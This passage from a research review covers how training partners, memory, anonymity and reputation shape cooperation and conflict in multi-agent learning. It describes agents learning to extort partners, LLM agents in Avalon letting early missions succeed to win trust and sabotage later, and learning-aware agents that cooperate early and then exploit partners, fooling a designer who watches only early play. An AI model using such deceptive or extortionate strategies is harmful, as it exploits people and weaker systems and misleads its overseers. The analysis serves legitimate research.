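So clearing every agent's memory after every task doesn't stop a population from adapting to its incentives. Selection can also change behaviour that nobody meant to select. For example, a team that kept the fastest negotiators might lose agents that take time to check a partner's record. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment never interacted, so it doesn't show that selection produces reputation-seeking.

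Their third condition is a control worth adopting. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen survivors. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which was not statistically significant but may mean that rewording alone tended to improve the prompts. Without this control, a designer could mistake the effects of copying for those of selection.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) applied selection to agents with reputations. Twelve agents took turns giving away resources, and each recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, but donors saw how the recipient had behaved towards others. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more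 cooperative and punished free-riders in increasingly elaborate ways, while GPT-4o groups became less trusting.

Strategies for handling reputations can therefore pass from one generation to the next even though the newcomers have no record. The models are old, though. Pilgrim and colleagues also point out that the study had no neutral control, so some of the change may have come from how the models rewrote strategies.

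### Memory after training

A designer who resets everything during training may still deploy the agent in a system that keeps notes. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) examines what happens when language models remember earlier games. Five GPT-5.1 agents with fixed names played 50 games of Avalon, in which two secretly "evil" players try to sabotage the missions of three "good" ones. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and everyone votes on it. The environment assigned roles at random for each game.

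At the end of each game, each agent learned everyone's role and wrote an assessment of its own play and an observation about each other player. In the next game it received its last three self-assessments and all its observations so far. The agents' weights stayed the same between games.

The agents used these notes, referring to past games 105 times, for example to argue for a pair of players that had been reliable before. Ellawela counted how often words such as "trustworthy" appeared in the notes other players wrote about each player during the first 20 games. In the next 30 games, the two players with the most such words joined a total of 150 approved teams, 46% more than the 103 joined by the two with the fewest. The difference was 38% after excluding the times when leaders chose themselves.

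This comparison covers four players in one series of games, so it can't establish that reputation caused the difference. All five agents were the same model, which suggests that their reputations came partly from the roles they happened to draw. Players wrote their observations after learning who had been evil, so the notes mixed hindsight with judgements of how each agent had played. Some agents became wary of the notes. In game 35, one warned that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player had drawn an evil role this time.

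Using a reputation is different from making a sacrifice to build one. Ellawela comes closest to measuring such sacrifices within single games. An evil player that lets an early mission succeed gives the other side a point, but may win enough trust to join later missions and sabotage them. Evil players did this in 27 of 76 games when the models reasoned only briefly, and in 9 of 12 when they reasoned for longer. The samples are small, and a separate set of six games with brief reasoning contained no cases. Clearing notes between games couldn't prevent this behaviour, because the player makes the sacrifice and benefits from it in the same game.

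Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, using five to ten players. The evil side won 40 games with memory and 48 without, a difference that could be chance. The games without memory removed both the agents' observations about other players and their self-assessments. A designer could instead delete only the observations, so that an agent keeps what it has learned about playing well but starts each game without opinions of its partners. The self-assessments would need checking too, because an agent may mention other players by name when it explains what went wrong. Giving every agent a new name would also stop agents from matching old notes to current players, but it would let agents shed a bad record.

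## Training against a varied population of partners

A reset limits how long an agent's actions can affect its partners, but the partners determine what those actions achieve. If every partner backs down when attacked, training rewards attacks. Designers often train agents with a varied pool of partners, because agents that train only with near-copies of themselves tend to fail with other partners.

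Most methods for building such pools come from research on zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner never met in training. In the games used in this research, all players receive the same reward, so an agent gains nothing by looking tough. A varied pool can also lead agents to cooperate when their interests conflict, but in the main experiment this happened because the agents first learned to put pressure on each other.

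### How agents learn to work with strangers

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself and tends to develop private conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers look identical and give a reward of 1, while the tenth gives 0.9. Copies that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1 every time. Agents from separate training runs have no way to agree on which of the nine to use, so on average they match about one time in nine.

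Their method, Other-Play, changes self-play as follows:

1. One policy controls both players.
2. Before each episode, the environment shuffles the labels of everything interchangeable, separately for each player. One player's lever 3 might be the other's lever 7.
3. Both players act, and training adjusts the policy to raise the shared reward.

A habit such as "choose lever 3" now fails even in training. The 0.9 lever is still recognizable after shuffling, so the policy learns to choose it and earns 0.9 both with copies of itself and with unfamiliar partners trained the same way.

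The method also seems to work when programmers implement it differently. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 176 policies using 22 versions of the code and kept the 11 versions whose agents played competently with their own copies. Agents from separate runs of the same code scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different versions scored 4.85. The test covered one cooperative game.

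Other-Play varies labels rather than partners. It would do little in Chicken because "yield" and "stand firm" have different payoffs, so their labels aren't interchangeable.

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a varied pool of partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, developed it for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. They first trained 32 agents separately in self-play so that each could develop its own conventions. They saved a copy of each agent at the start of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners of varying skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to maximize its score with partners drawn at random from the pool.

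Including unskilled partners in training greatly improved the new agent's results. When paired with a program that imitated human players, the agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups an episode, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained with just the finished versions of the 32 agents. With an untrained partner, the number fell from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the partners' neural networks as well brought no further improvement.

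Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them and can't gain by changing what they learn. In a game of conflict, freezing would likewise remove an agent's incentive to train its partners to fear it. But a frozen partner with memory can still respond to an attack within the episode.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, train partners to behave differently from one another. Each partner trains with a copy of itself and earns the task reward plus a bonus for actions that the population as a whole rarely takes. The bonus raises the entropy of the population's average policy, meaning that the policy spreads its choices more evenly across actions. Despite the title, the method isn't evolutionary population training.

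This measure can be high either because partners differ or because they act at random. The average of two partners is an even split if one always turns left and the other always turns right, but also if both follow the same strategy of choosing at random each time. In one kitchen layout, the strongest bonuses raised the entropy from 0.988 to 1.791, the maximum for a game with six actions. That figure alone doesn't show whether the partners had different strategies or were acting at random.

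Zhao and colleagues then train the final agent against this population, drawing partners more often when the agent scores badly with them. This keeps the agent from neglecting difficult partners in a cooperative game, but in Chicken it could reverse what the agent learns. Suppose a pool contains three partners that always yield and two that always stand firm, and the agent can't tell them apart. Under the payoffs from the start of the report, the agent does better by standing firm if fewer than half of the partners it meets stand firm. If the designer draws partners evenly, the agent meets a firm one 40% of the time and learns to stand firm. But the agent scores worst with firm partners, so a rule that samples partners by the rank of these scores could raise the firm partners' share to 60%, and the agent would learn to yield.

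### What newer methods add

Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, reduce the computation needed to train agents with a large, varied population by having partners share most of one neural network. In a game where two players had to coordinate on one of many options, agents trained with a population of two were mostly unable to work with strangers, while those trained with larger populations did much better.

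Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalise each partner for entering certain states, such as a particular square, so it has to find another way to do the task. The final agent trains with these partners but without the penalties. In a test where four agents had to reach four different destinations, agents from ordinary self-play scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with agents from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957.

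*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) builds training partners from written descriptions. A language model proposes many styles of play, such as a cook that specialises in putting onions into pots, and selects the best. It then writes a program for each style, and another model checks whether the program's play matches the description. In Overcooked, agents that trained with only one or two distinct styles scored about zero with at least one of the four test partners. With three or more styles, the average score with the most difficult partner rose to as much as 39. Measured variety stopped increasing after four styles. All the test partners were scripts, so the study doesn't show how well the agents would work with people.

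This approach may be the most useful for designers who care about conflict, because they can directly request a partner that gives way until someone attacks it, then retaliates for five rounds. A method that only rewards unusual movement might never produce that partner. Teiletche and colleagues didn't try the approach for this purpose.

Varying the environment can also help. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained partners across many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with those partners across the same range. They also had it predict what would happen next, which requires some understanding of the partner. In a simpler foraging game with unfamiliar partners and locations, an earlier method that varied only the environment scored about half as much as theirs. In Overcooked, 73 people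 scored higher with the new agent than with any of five alternatives, and rated it the most adaptable.

A varied pool of training partners can still leave out an important strategy. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a cooking game in which players could make onion soup or tomato soup. A method designed to produce varied partners never produced one that used tomatoes, because mixing the two strategies could ruin the game beyond recovery. Agents trained with that pool did badly with people.

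More variety doesn't always lead an agent to adapt. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested this with a signalling game in which each partner used a private code. With a small pool of partners, a single agent learned to work out which code its partner was using. As the pool grew, it came to play the same cautious strategy with everyone. The researchers got better results by grouping similar partners, training a specialist for each group, and choosing a specialist once the partner's behaviour showed which group it belonged to. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also groups partners by strategy, but trains one agent that takes the group as an input.

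### What changes when interests conflict

In a game with a shared reward, an agent can't gain by making its partner back down. If two cooks meet in a narrow corridor and one refuses to move, both lose the same reward because their soup is delayed. None of these studies therefore shows whether training with a varied pool of partners makes agents more or less willing to back down.

Some of their lessons should still apply. An agent trained with a pool of partners that never retaliate has no chance to learn what retaliation looks like. Agents can also learn to recognise a partner's habits from its behaviour without knowing its name, but how they use this depends on the rewards. An agent that notices its partner never fetches onions will fetch them itself because both benefit, whereas in Chicken, an agent that notices its partner never fights back will take everything.

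Even agents that want to cooperate can fail if they have learned different ideas of a fair deal. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call a game a bargaining problem if it has several efficient stable outcomes and the players prefer different ones. Chicken fits this definition, because each player prefers the outcome in which the other yields. One of their examples is a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option:

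| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A designer who wants the highest total would train an agent to choose B, which gives 5 instead of 4. A designer who cares most about the worse-off player would train an agent to choose S, which gives that player 2 instead of 1. If these two agents play each other, both get nothing, although each was trained to cooperate.

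Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can switch between ideas of fairness, and report that these agents cooperate significantly more. This can only help to a limited extent, because an agent that accepts whatever terms its partner insists on can be exploited, while one that never changes its terms will sometimes fail to reach a deal.

### The Weis experiment

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on partner variety when interests conflict. Its agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds with the same partner. Each player earned 1 a round if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 and the other lost 1.

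Each learner spent half its episodes with another learner and half with a scripted partner. A scripted partner had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The team drew all five at random between 0 and 1. Learners could remember the whole episode but received no information about who their partner was.

The team tried two learning algorithms, A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement. A2C is a standard method in which each agent learns to increase its own reward and treats its partner as part of the environment. Predictive Policy Improvement trains a network to predict how a game will continue, starting with 200,000 games between scripted players. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts towards the action that leads to more reward.

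With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other. The team then removed parts of the set-up:

| What learners trained with | Information about the partner | Result between learners |
|---|---|---|
| Half learners, half random scripts | None | Cooperation |
| Half learners, half random scripts | A script's full strategy, or a signal that the partner is a learner | Mutual defection |
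| Another learner only | None | Mutual defection |

For the predictive algorithm, the last condition also replaced the preparatory games between scripted players with random moves, so two things changed at once. But A2C, which had no such preparation, also ended up in mutual defection, so the scripted partners themselves seem to matter.

Learners in the middle row's condition received the complete set of probabilities that governed a scripted partner's play, which is much more than a name. This difference matters when deciding whether to hide names. A bare name would have been useless here, because the scripts were drawn at random and a learner would hardly ever have met the same one twice. The experiment shows that cooperation disappears when agents no longer have to work out a partner's strategy from its behaviour. In a small fixed pool, stable names might have a similar effect, because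 an agent's weights could store the right response to each name, but this is an inference.

The experiment also does not measure reputation. Partners stay together for the whole episode and no one else observes them, so an agent can gain only by influencing its current partner.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain their result with a mechanism that Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues had found in a more complex set-up in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), and they tested it one stage at a time.

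The first agent trained only against scripted partners. It learned to recognise a partner's strategy within an episode and switch to the most profitable reply, which was probably to defect against most partners. At these payoffs, defecting always gains the agent 1 immediately, and a partner's cooperation is always worth 2. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the partner at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. If scripted partners reacted only to the agent's last move, about one in eight would meet that condition.

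The team then froze this adaptable agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the other side's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that simple rules can do this. One such rule for these payoffs is:

- If the partner defected last round, defect.
- If the partner cooperated last round, cooperate with probability 5/7 and defect otherwise.

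A partner that always cooperates with this rule earns 0.43 a round, while the extorter earns 1.29. A partner that always defects soon earns nothing. An agent that seeks the most profitable reply will therefore cooperate, although it earns only a third as much as the extorter.

In the experiment, the extorter earned about 0.9 a round with the predictive algorithm and 1.25 with A2C. Mutual cooperation would have earned it 1, so with the predictive algorithm it was keeping the larger share of a smaller total. With A2C it earned more than it would have from mutual cooperation, which at these payoffs left its partner with at most 0.5.

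Finally, the team trained two extorters together. Each now had a partner that made cooperating more profitable than defecting. Each became more cooperative during an episode, and training reinforced this from one episode to the next. A strategy that cooperates more readily also extorts less, so both moved towards ordinary cooperation. With A2C, however, some pairs later returned to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

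In a pool that mixes scripted partners with learners, the scripted partners keep rewarding adaptation. This makes each learner open to pressure, which the other learners apply at the same time. If a pool contains only learners, they have little reason to learn to adapt, so defection stays the best reply.

Meulemans and colleagues had found the same pattern with a different kind of variety. Their pools mixed ordinary learners, which update their weights often and see only the current episode, with "learning-aware" agents, which can watch their partners learn over many episodes. The learning-aware agents extorted the ordinary learners and cooperated with each other. Without ordinary learners in the pool, they defected against each other. The training algorithm also mattered, since an older method produced defection throughout the same mixed pool.

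### Whether this counts as success

Weis and colleagues present their result as a scalable path to cooperation, and there is a good case for this. Earlier methods needed special mechanisms to predict how a partner would learn, while theirs needs only memory, ordinary reinforcement learning and varied partners. Language models already have memory and train on text by many kinds of people, so similar cooperation might emerge in them without anyone planning it.

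There is some evidence that pressure can reduce fighting. Meulemans and colleagues also used a two-player version of Clean Up, in which players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Each player can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Learning-aware agents that trained in a mixed pool zapped each other less than agents trained with older methods, and divided the cleaning more fairly. This is one of the few results in this literature on something like escalation.

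But cooperation of this kind depends on the partner's ability to resist exploitation. Early in training, the agents of Weis and colleagues tried to extort each other at the start of an episode before becoming more cooperative. They mostly defected against partners they identified as scripts that didn't behave like tit-for-tat. In two-player Clean Up, learning-aware agents got ordinary learners to do most of the cleaning. Though exploited, the ordinary learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with older methods.

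Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents that first led ordinary learners to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, then exploited them towards the end of the series. A designer who watched only the first part of the series would have mistaken the learning-aware agents for reliable partners.

Whether the training succeeded therefore depends on who the agent will meet. Equally capable agents may pressure each other into a fair outcome. But if the agent will deal with people, simpler programs or anyone else who can't easily retaliate, the designer has trained it to detect that weakness and exploit it.

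### When neither side gives way

An agent that has learned to apply pressure may meet a partner that doesn't respond to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that always defects does limited damage, because an adaptable agent soon defects too and both earn nothing.

Two extorters that don't adapt also end up with almost nothing. If both follow the 5/7 rule and begin by cooperating, one of them soon defects, the other responds in kind, and after about five rounds on average they are stuck in mutual defection. The choice between extorting a partner and simply cooperating then has these approximate payoffs per round:

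| | Partner always cooperates | Partner extorts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always cooperates | 1, 1 | 0.43, 1.29 |
| Agent extorts | 1.29, 0.43 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, so a reputation for never accepting less than the larger share could be valuable, even though the agents are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a reputation for always defecting is worth little. With these numbers, extorting is the better strategy as long as fewer than about 40% of partners also extort.

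Extorting a partner that retaliates against every defection earns less than cooperating with it. Against tit-for-tat, an extorter earns about 8 points on average over 100 rounds, compared with 100 if it had cooperated, because its first unprovoked defection starts a cycle that ends in mutual defection.

Meulemans and colleagues observed mutual extortion when they studied LOLA, a 2018 method in which an agent anticipates how its partner will learn. The agents cooperated when they looked only a few learning steps ahead, but both earned little when they looked many steps ahead. Each was relying on the other to give in eventually. They hadn't simply given up on cooperation, since the same policy successfully extorted a new, ordinary learner. The problem eased when the team also made each agent respond to its partner's current policy.

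Weis and colleagues' learners could escape this trap because both kept changing during training. An agent deployed with frozen weights can adapt only within an episode. The team measured cooperation between agents that had trained together, which is weak evidence of how well agents from two companies would cooperate if they had different ideas of how much each should get. Stastny and colleagues' trade-off also applies here, in that an agent that adapts more readily has fewer breakdowns but is easier to extort.

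The danger is probably greater in a dispute like Chicken. To extort a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent has to cooperate often enough to make the partner's cooperation worthwhile. In Chicken, it only has to stand firm every time, because an adaptable partner's best reply is to yield. Training that teaches agents to adapt may therefore reward stubbornness more directly in Chicken. Weis and colleagues tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is unknown whether mutual pressure in Chicken would settle into peaceful turn-taking, a pecking order or repeated fights.

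### Choosing the mix of partners

"Varied" is too vague a description for a pool in which interests conflict. What an agent learns depends on how its partners respond to pressure:

| Partner's behaviour in a dispute | What it is likely to teach |
|---|---|
| Always yields | Take everything, and attack early to find out who yields |
| Yields until attacked, then stands firm | Restraint, if such partners are common enough |
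| Always stands firm | Recognise this quickly and yield |
| Attacks, but backs off when resisted | Fight back, because resistance works |
| Also learning | Apply pressure and respond to it, with uncertain results |

These predictions are based on the payoffs, and a designer would have to test them. The last two kinds of partner deserve the most attention. An agent has no reason to fight a bully that never backs off, because resistance only adds to the damage. But it gains by fighting a bully that does back off, and it may carry that habit over to partners that were never a threat. Removing these partners from training may leave an agent easy to exploit, because it will never have found resistance worthwhile.

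The ratio of retaliators to pushovers needed to make attacking a losing choice depends on the payoffs and the length of the match. Suppose a match of Chicken lasts 100 rounds and every partner yields at first. An agent that attacks in the first round gains 200 points over the match against a partner that always yields, compared with yielding throughout. Against a partner that stands firm after the first attack, it gains 2 points in the first round and loses 1 in each of the other 99, because it now has to yield to a hawk. Attacking is therefore a losing choice only if retaliators outnumber pushovers by slightly more than two to one. In a ten-round match, the ratio has to be nearly three to one. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the start of the report, roughly equal numbers are enough in a 100-round match. The agent still gains 2 points a round against a pushover, but once a retaliator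 stops cooperating, the agent earns 1 a round instead of 3, so it loses 2 a round rather than 1.

Random strategies are a poor substitute for choosing these shares. They produce many kinds of partners, but few that respond strongly enough to the agent's behavior to make restraint worthwhile.

Partners that yield easily can also make learners more aggressive towards each other. Suppose agents play single anonymous rounds of Chicken, so that nobody can retaliate, and the learners settle at the point where yielding and standing firm earn the same payoff.

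| Scripted part of the pool | How often learners stand firm | How often both stand firm when two learners meet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| A quarter always yield | 67% | 44% |
| Half always yield | 100% | 100% |
| A quarter always stand firm | 33% | 11% |

Adding gentle scripted partners to training can make the learners more aggressive, even if the designer hoped for the opposite. Because the scripted partners yield, more learners can benefit from standing firm, and they also stand firm against each other because they can't tell which partners are scripted. If the designer then removes the scripted partners and deploys the learners together, they will fight more than if they had trained without those partners, at least until further training changes them. Adding firm partners reduces fighting between learners by teaching them to give in to strangers, but this would make them easy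 to exploit after deployment.

Designers also choose what share of the partners are learners. Weis and colleagues found defection when all partners were learners and cooperation when half were. When all partners were scripted, the agent adapted well and was easy to extort. The results don't show what happens at other shares, or whether using half learners would also produce cooperation in another game. A designer could repeat the training with a quarter and three quarters learners, and record how often agents fight each kind of partner. A single overall rate would hide the difference if agents rarely fought other learners but often fought scripted partners.

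## How much cooperation is lost when agents cannot be recognised

Hiding names, enlarging the pool of partners and wiping records all weaken an agent's reason to fight for a reputation, but they can also weaken its reason to help. The best measurement of the lost cooperation comes from Clean Up, the river-cleaning game described earlier, where groups of people cleaned 15% less and groups of trained agents 29% less when players couldn't tell each other apart.

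The loss may be very different in other games, because it depends on what was sustaining cooperation beforehand. In most of the experiments with trained agents, the researchers had built part of what sustained it into the agents' reward or into their partners.

### Clean Up with people and with agents

*Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describe the same experiment. Five players move around a map with an orchard and a river, and each earns points for the apples it picks. As pollution builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but it can't pick apples while cleaning.

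The team recruited 120 people and put them in 24 groups. Each group played seven episodes of about two minutes in which players could recognise each other, and seven in which they couldn't. Half the groups played the anonymous episodes first. The team also trained 120 agents for each condition, drawing five at random for each training episode, and then tested them in groups of five with their weights frozen.

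| Average per group and episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Group return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

When players could not be recognised, returns fell by 20% for people and 44% for agents. The two versions of the game differed, so the larger fall doesn't show that agents depend more on recognition. In the human version, apples grew at full speed until pollution covered 30% of the river, and stopped growing at 60%. In the agents' version, any pollution slowed the apples' growth, and they stopped growing at 32%, so the same neglect did more damage. A designer who plans to mask names should check how quickly the shared resource deteriorates when agents contribute a little less.

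Anonymous groups of people still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones, and anonymous groups of agents did 71% as much, so Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that anonymity destroys cooperation in this setting seems too strong. The human groups also did not get significantly worse over their seven anonymous episodes, whereas cooperation among strangers in Duffy and Ochs's Prisoner's Dilemma almost disappeared with experience.

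The payoffs may explain the difference. The team classed each person in each episode as a cleaner or a free-rider, depending on whether they had cleaned for at least 76 steps, and compared how many apples they picked:

| | The other four clean | None of the others clean |
|---|---|---|
| Player cleans | 372 | 150 |
| Player free-rides | 466 | 110 |

These payoffs have the same order as in the game of Chicken. A player does best by leaving the cleaning to others, but if nobody else cleans, it does better to clean than to go without apples. So somebody has a reason to clean even among strangers. The comparison is rough because people chose for themselves how much to clean, and the more skilful players may have chosen differently from the rest.

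If the payoffs do resemble Chicken, agents in Clean Up also have a conflict over who does the cleaning. An agent known never to clean could leave the work to the others, so this supposedly cooperative game might reward a reputation for refusing to clean. Neither paper tests this.

The turn-taking score measures how evenly players rotate into the river. It is 0 if one player takes every turn and 1 if all four others go between each player's turns. Five equally active players entering in a random order would score about 0.59. Identifiable agents scored well above this, at 0.75, but people scored only 0.62. Both papers describe turn-taking as the way people and agents solved the problem, but these scores support that more clearly for the agents than for people.

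Anonymity seems to have reduced coordination as well as effort, at least among the agents. In the team's statistical analysis, better turn-taking accounted for 124 of the 265 points that agents gained from being identifiable. A designer who logs only how much agents contribute would miss this part of the loss.

### What anonymity removed

The experiment with people can't separate the effect of hiding identities from the effect of removing a public record, because the anonymous condition did both. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players had the same colour, and people saw only their own bar.

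The record probably mattered, since 94% of participants reported paying attention to the group's bars. Participants also cared more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, rating their concern at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.8 when they were anonymous. This fits a reputational explanation, although Hughes and colleagues don't claim to have shown that reputation caused the difference.

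For the agents, the team wrote a concern for reputation into the reward. Each agent received its reward from the game plus this term:

−α × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − β × (excess above the average)

The team drew α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20 for each agent. The penalty for falling short of the average was therefore about fifteen times the penalty for exceeding it by the same amount. The team measured cleaning as a running total that shrank by 3% at every step, so an act of cleaning lost half its weight in 23 steps.

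An agent with this reward has a reason to clean even if other agents never treat it better as a result, so it may not be cleaning to earn a reputation. The study therefore shows how anonymity affects a built-in concern for reputation, but not that agents would learn this concern from picking apples. Hughes and colleagues note that most learning algorithms don't cooperate in Clean Up at all.

The anonymous condition also interfered with the reward, because agents judged the group's average from what they observed. According to McKee and colleagues, anonymous agents received information only about players within nine squares. An agent in the orchard might then compare itself mainly with other apple-pickers, find that it had cleaned as much as they had, and escape the penalty. Hughes and colleagues instead describe adding heavy noise to the information, which also distorts the average that an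 agent compares itself with.

How the bonus for contributing is calculated matters to anyone copying the method. If the training system uses its own accurate records, hiding names from the agents leaves the bonus intact, and much of the cooperation might survive. Hughes and colleagues similarly expect that anonymity would not affect agents with certain other built-in motives, such as a dislike of earning more than the rest of the group, because those motives don't depend on who did what. They did not test this prediction.

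Each group of agents was trained and tested in the same condition, so the results don't show what happens if a designer hides names only after training. The human participants switched conditions halfway through, and how much they cleaned depended on the condition they were in, not on which came first.

### The missing count of penalties

Every player in Clean Up also had a tool for penalising others. A person could give up 4 points to take 40 from another player, and an agent could give up 1 to take 50. Neither McKee and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues report how often players used the tool in either condition, so their reported results don't show how anonymity affects conflict. Hughes and colleagues explain only that they left the tool's settings unchanged because they were studying a form of reputation that works without punishment.

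Without that count, the returns are also harder to interpret. Each penalty reduces the group's total by 44 points among people and 51 among agents. If the returns include these losses, five or six extra penalties per episode would explain the whole gap between identifiable and anonymous groups. The fall in cleaning doesn't have this problem, so it is the safer measure of lost cooperation.

Anonymity might have led players to penalise each other more, because victims couldn't identify their attackers later, or less, because players couldn't tell who had been idle. Anyone who repeats the experiment can settle this by logging each penalty with the attacker, the target and the target's recent cleaning.

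### Learning to use reputations from the game's rewards

If agents have no built-in concern for reputation, recognising each other may not be enough to make them cooperate. The Q-learning agents of Anastassacos and colleagues mostly defected even though a central observer labelled every partner for them, so masking would have removed hardly any cooperation.

Anastassacos and colleagues trace the failure to two coordination problems. First, agents have to agree on how to respond to the labels. "Cooperate with good partners" and "cooperate with bad partners" can both sustain cooperation, but only if everyone follows the same rule. Second, without a central observer, they also have to agree on which behaviour earns which label, even though they receive no reward for judging others.

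The team tried two remedies in a game where cooperating gave the partner five times what the cooperator gave up. The first added fixed agents that cooperate only with good partners. The second rewarded each learner partly for what its policy would earn against itself, which favours cooperation because two cooperators earn more than two defectors.

| Remedy | Central observer assigns labels | Agents assign labels themselves |
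|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly defection | Defection |
| Fixed agents | Reliable cooperation once they make up 20% of the population | 30% cooperation among learners, even when half the population is fixed |
| Changed reward | Up to 75% cooperation | No consistent cooperation |
| Both | At least 90% cooperation with 5% fixed agents | 80% cooperation with 50% fixed agents |

The changed reward gave agents a reason to cooperate but didn't determine what the labels meant. Some learners cooperated with partners labelled good and others with partners labelled bad, which kept cooperation below 75%. Fixed agents solved this by making a good label valuable from the start.

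In COOPER, the method of Song and colleagues, each agent keeps a score for every other agent and updates it in two steps:

1. Before playing, it combines its own scores with those of its neighbours in a fixed social network. This is the gossip step.
2. After playing, it adjusts its partner's score based on their last two encounters.

Song and colleagues say the method learns entirely from the game's rewards, with no bonus for having a good reputation. But training also pushes each agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores. This helps agents agree but doesn't tell them which behaviour is good, so it is a weaker assumption than a ready-made norm.

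COOPER agents learned to cooperate in a donation game where the recipient gained only 1.7 times what the donor gave up. This was a much weaker incentive than in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiments. In a version of CoinGame, where agents had to move around a map, the improvement was modest.

The team then removed each source of information in turn. Cooperation fell noticeably without gossip. When agents couldn't learn from direct encounters, cooperation never emerged, because gossip then had no connection to what anyone had done. This suggests that hiding names would do more harm than stopping gossip in a population like this one, because an agent that can't recognise its partner can use neither its own experience nor anyone else's.

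Agents could cooperate at high rates without rewarding helpers. In fully connected networks, they tended to defect against partners they had cooperated with before and cooperate with those they had defected against. This looks more like taking turns than rewarding a good reputation. To find out whether agents value good reputations, a designer therefore has to vary a partner's record and see how the agents respond.

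Song and colleagues found clearer evidence of reputation-seeking when they put one COOPER agent among nine scripted agents that defected unless a partner's score was high enough. The COOPER agent cooperated enough to meet their threshold and then benefited from their cooperation. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with partners that cooperated unconditionally. The team thinks it didn't exploit them fully because other agents would have found out.

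In both studies, agents trained on ordinary rewards learned to build reputations more easily when some of their partners already responded to reputations. The same should apply to reputations for toughness, though neither study tested this. If a designer added scripted agents that backed away from known fighters, learners could gain by fighting in front of them.

### How far news about an agent should spread

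Hiding an agent's identity removes everyone's information about it, but a designer can also limit how far that information spreads. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) varied the spread in two games, one of which let agents attack each other.

Agents judged each other by fixed rules and averaged their opinions with those of agents within a set distance. Each agent's reward was its game payoff plus its current reputation, a number between −1 and 1 based on the whole population's opinions. Changing the distance therefore changed what agents knew about others but left the direct reward for a good reputation in place.

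In the first game, 15 agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma at tables of five, which were reshuffled before every round. Agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds when they had reputations and consistently defected when they had none. But removing reputations took away a direct reward for cooperating as well as information about agents' records. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by 1 a round, while moving its reputation from −1 to 1 added 2, so cooperation was worthwhile even if no partner responded to the agent's record.

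How far opinions spread through gossip made little difference in this game, because agents could quickly find out everything for themselves. Each agent saw four others play in every round, so after ten rounds it had a 97% chance of having met any particular agent.

The second game was Harvest, in which ten agents pick apples that regrow only if the agents leave enough behind. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. In earlier research, agents without reputations first stripped the orchard, then learned to keep rivals away with the beam, which left enough apples for the remaining agents.

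Wu and Silva's rules lowered an agent's reputation if others saw it take one of the last apples or fire at an agent in good standing. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation had no penalty. The results after training were:

| How far opinions spread | Apples and sustainability | Fighting | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
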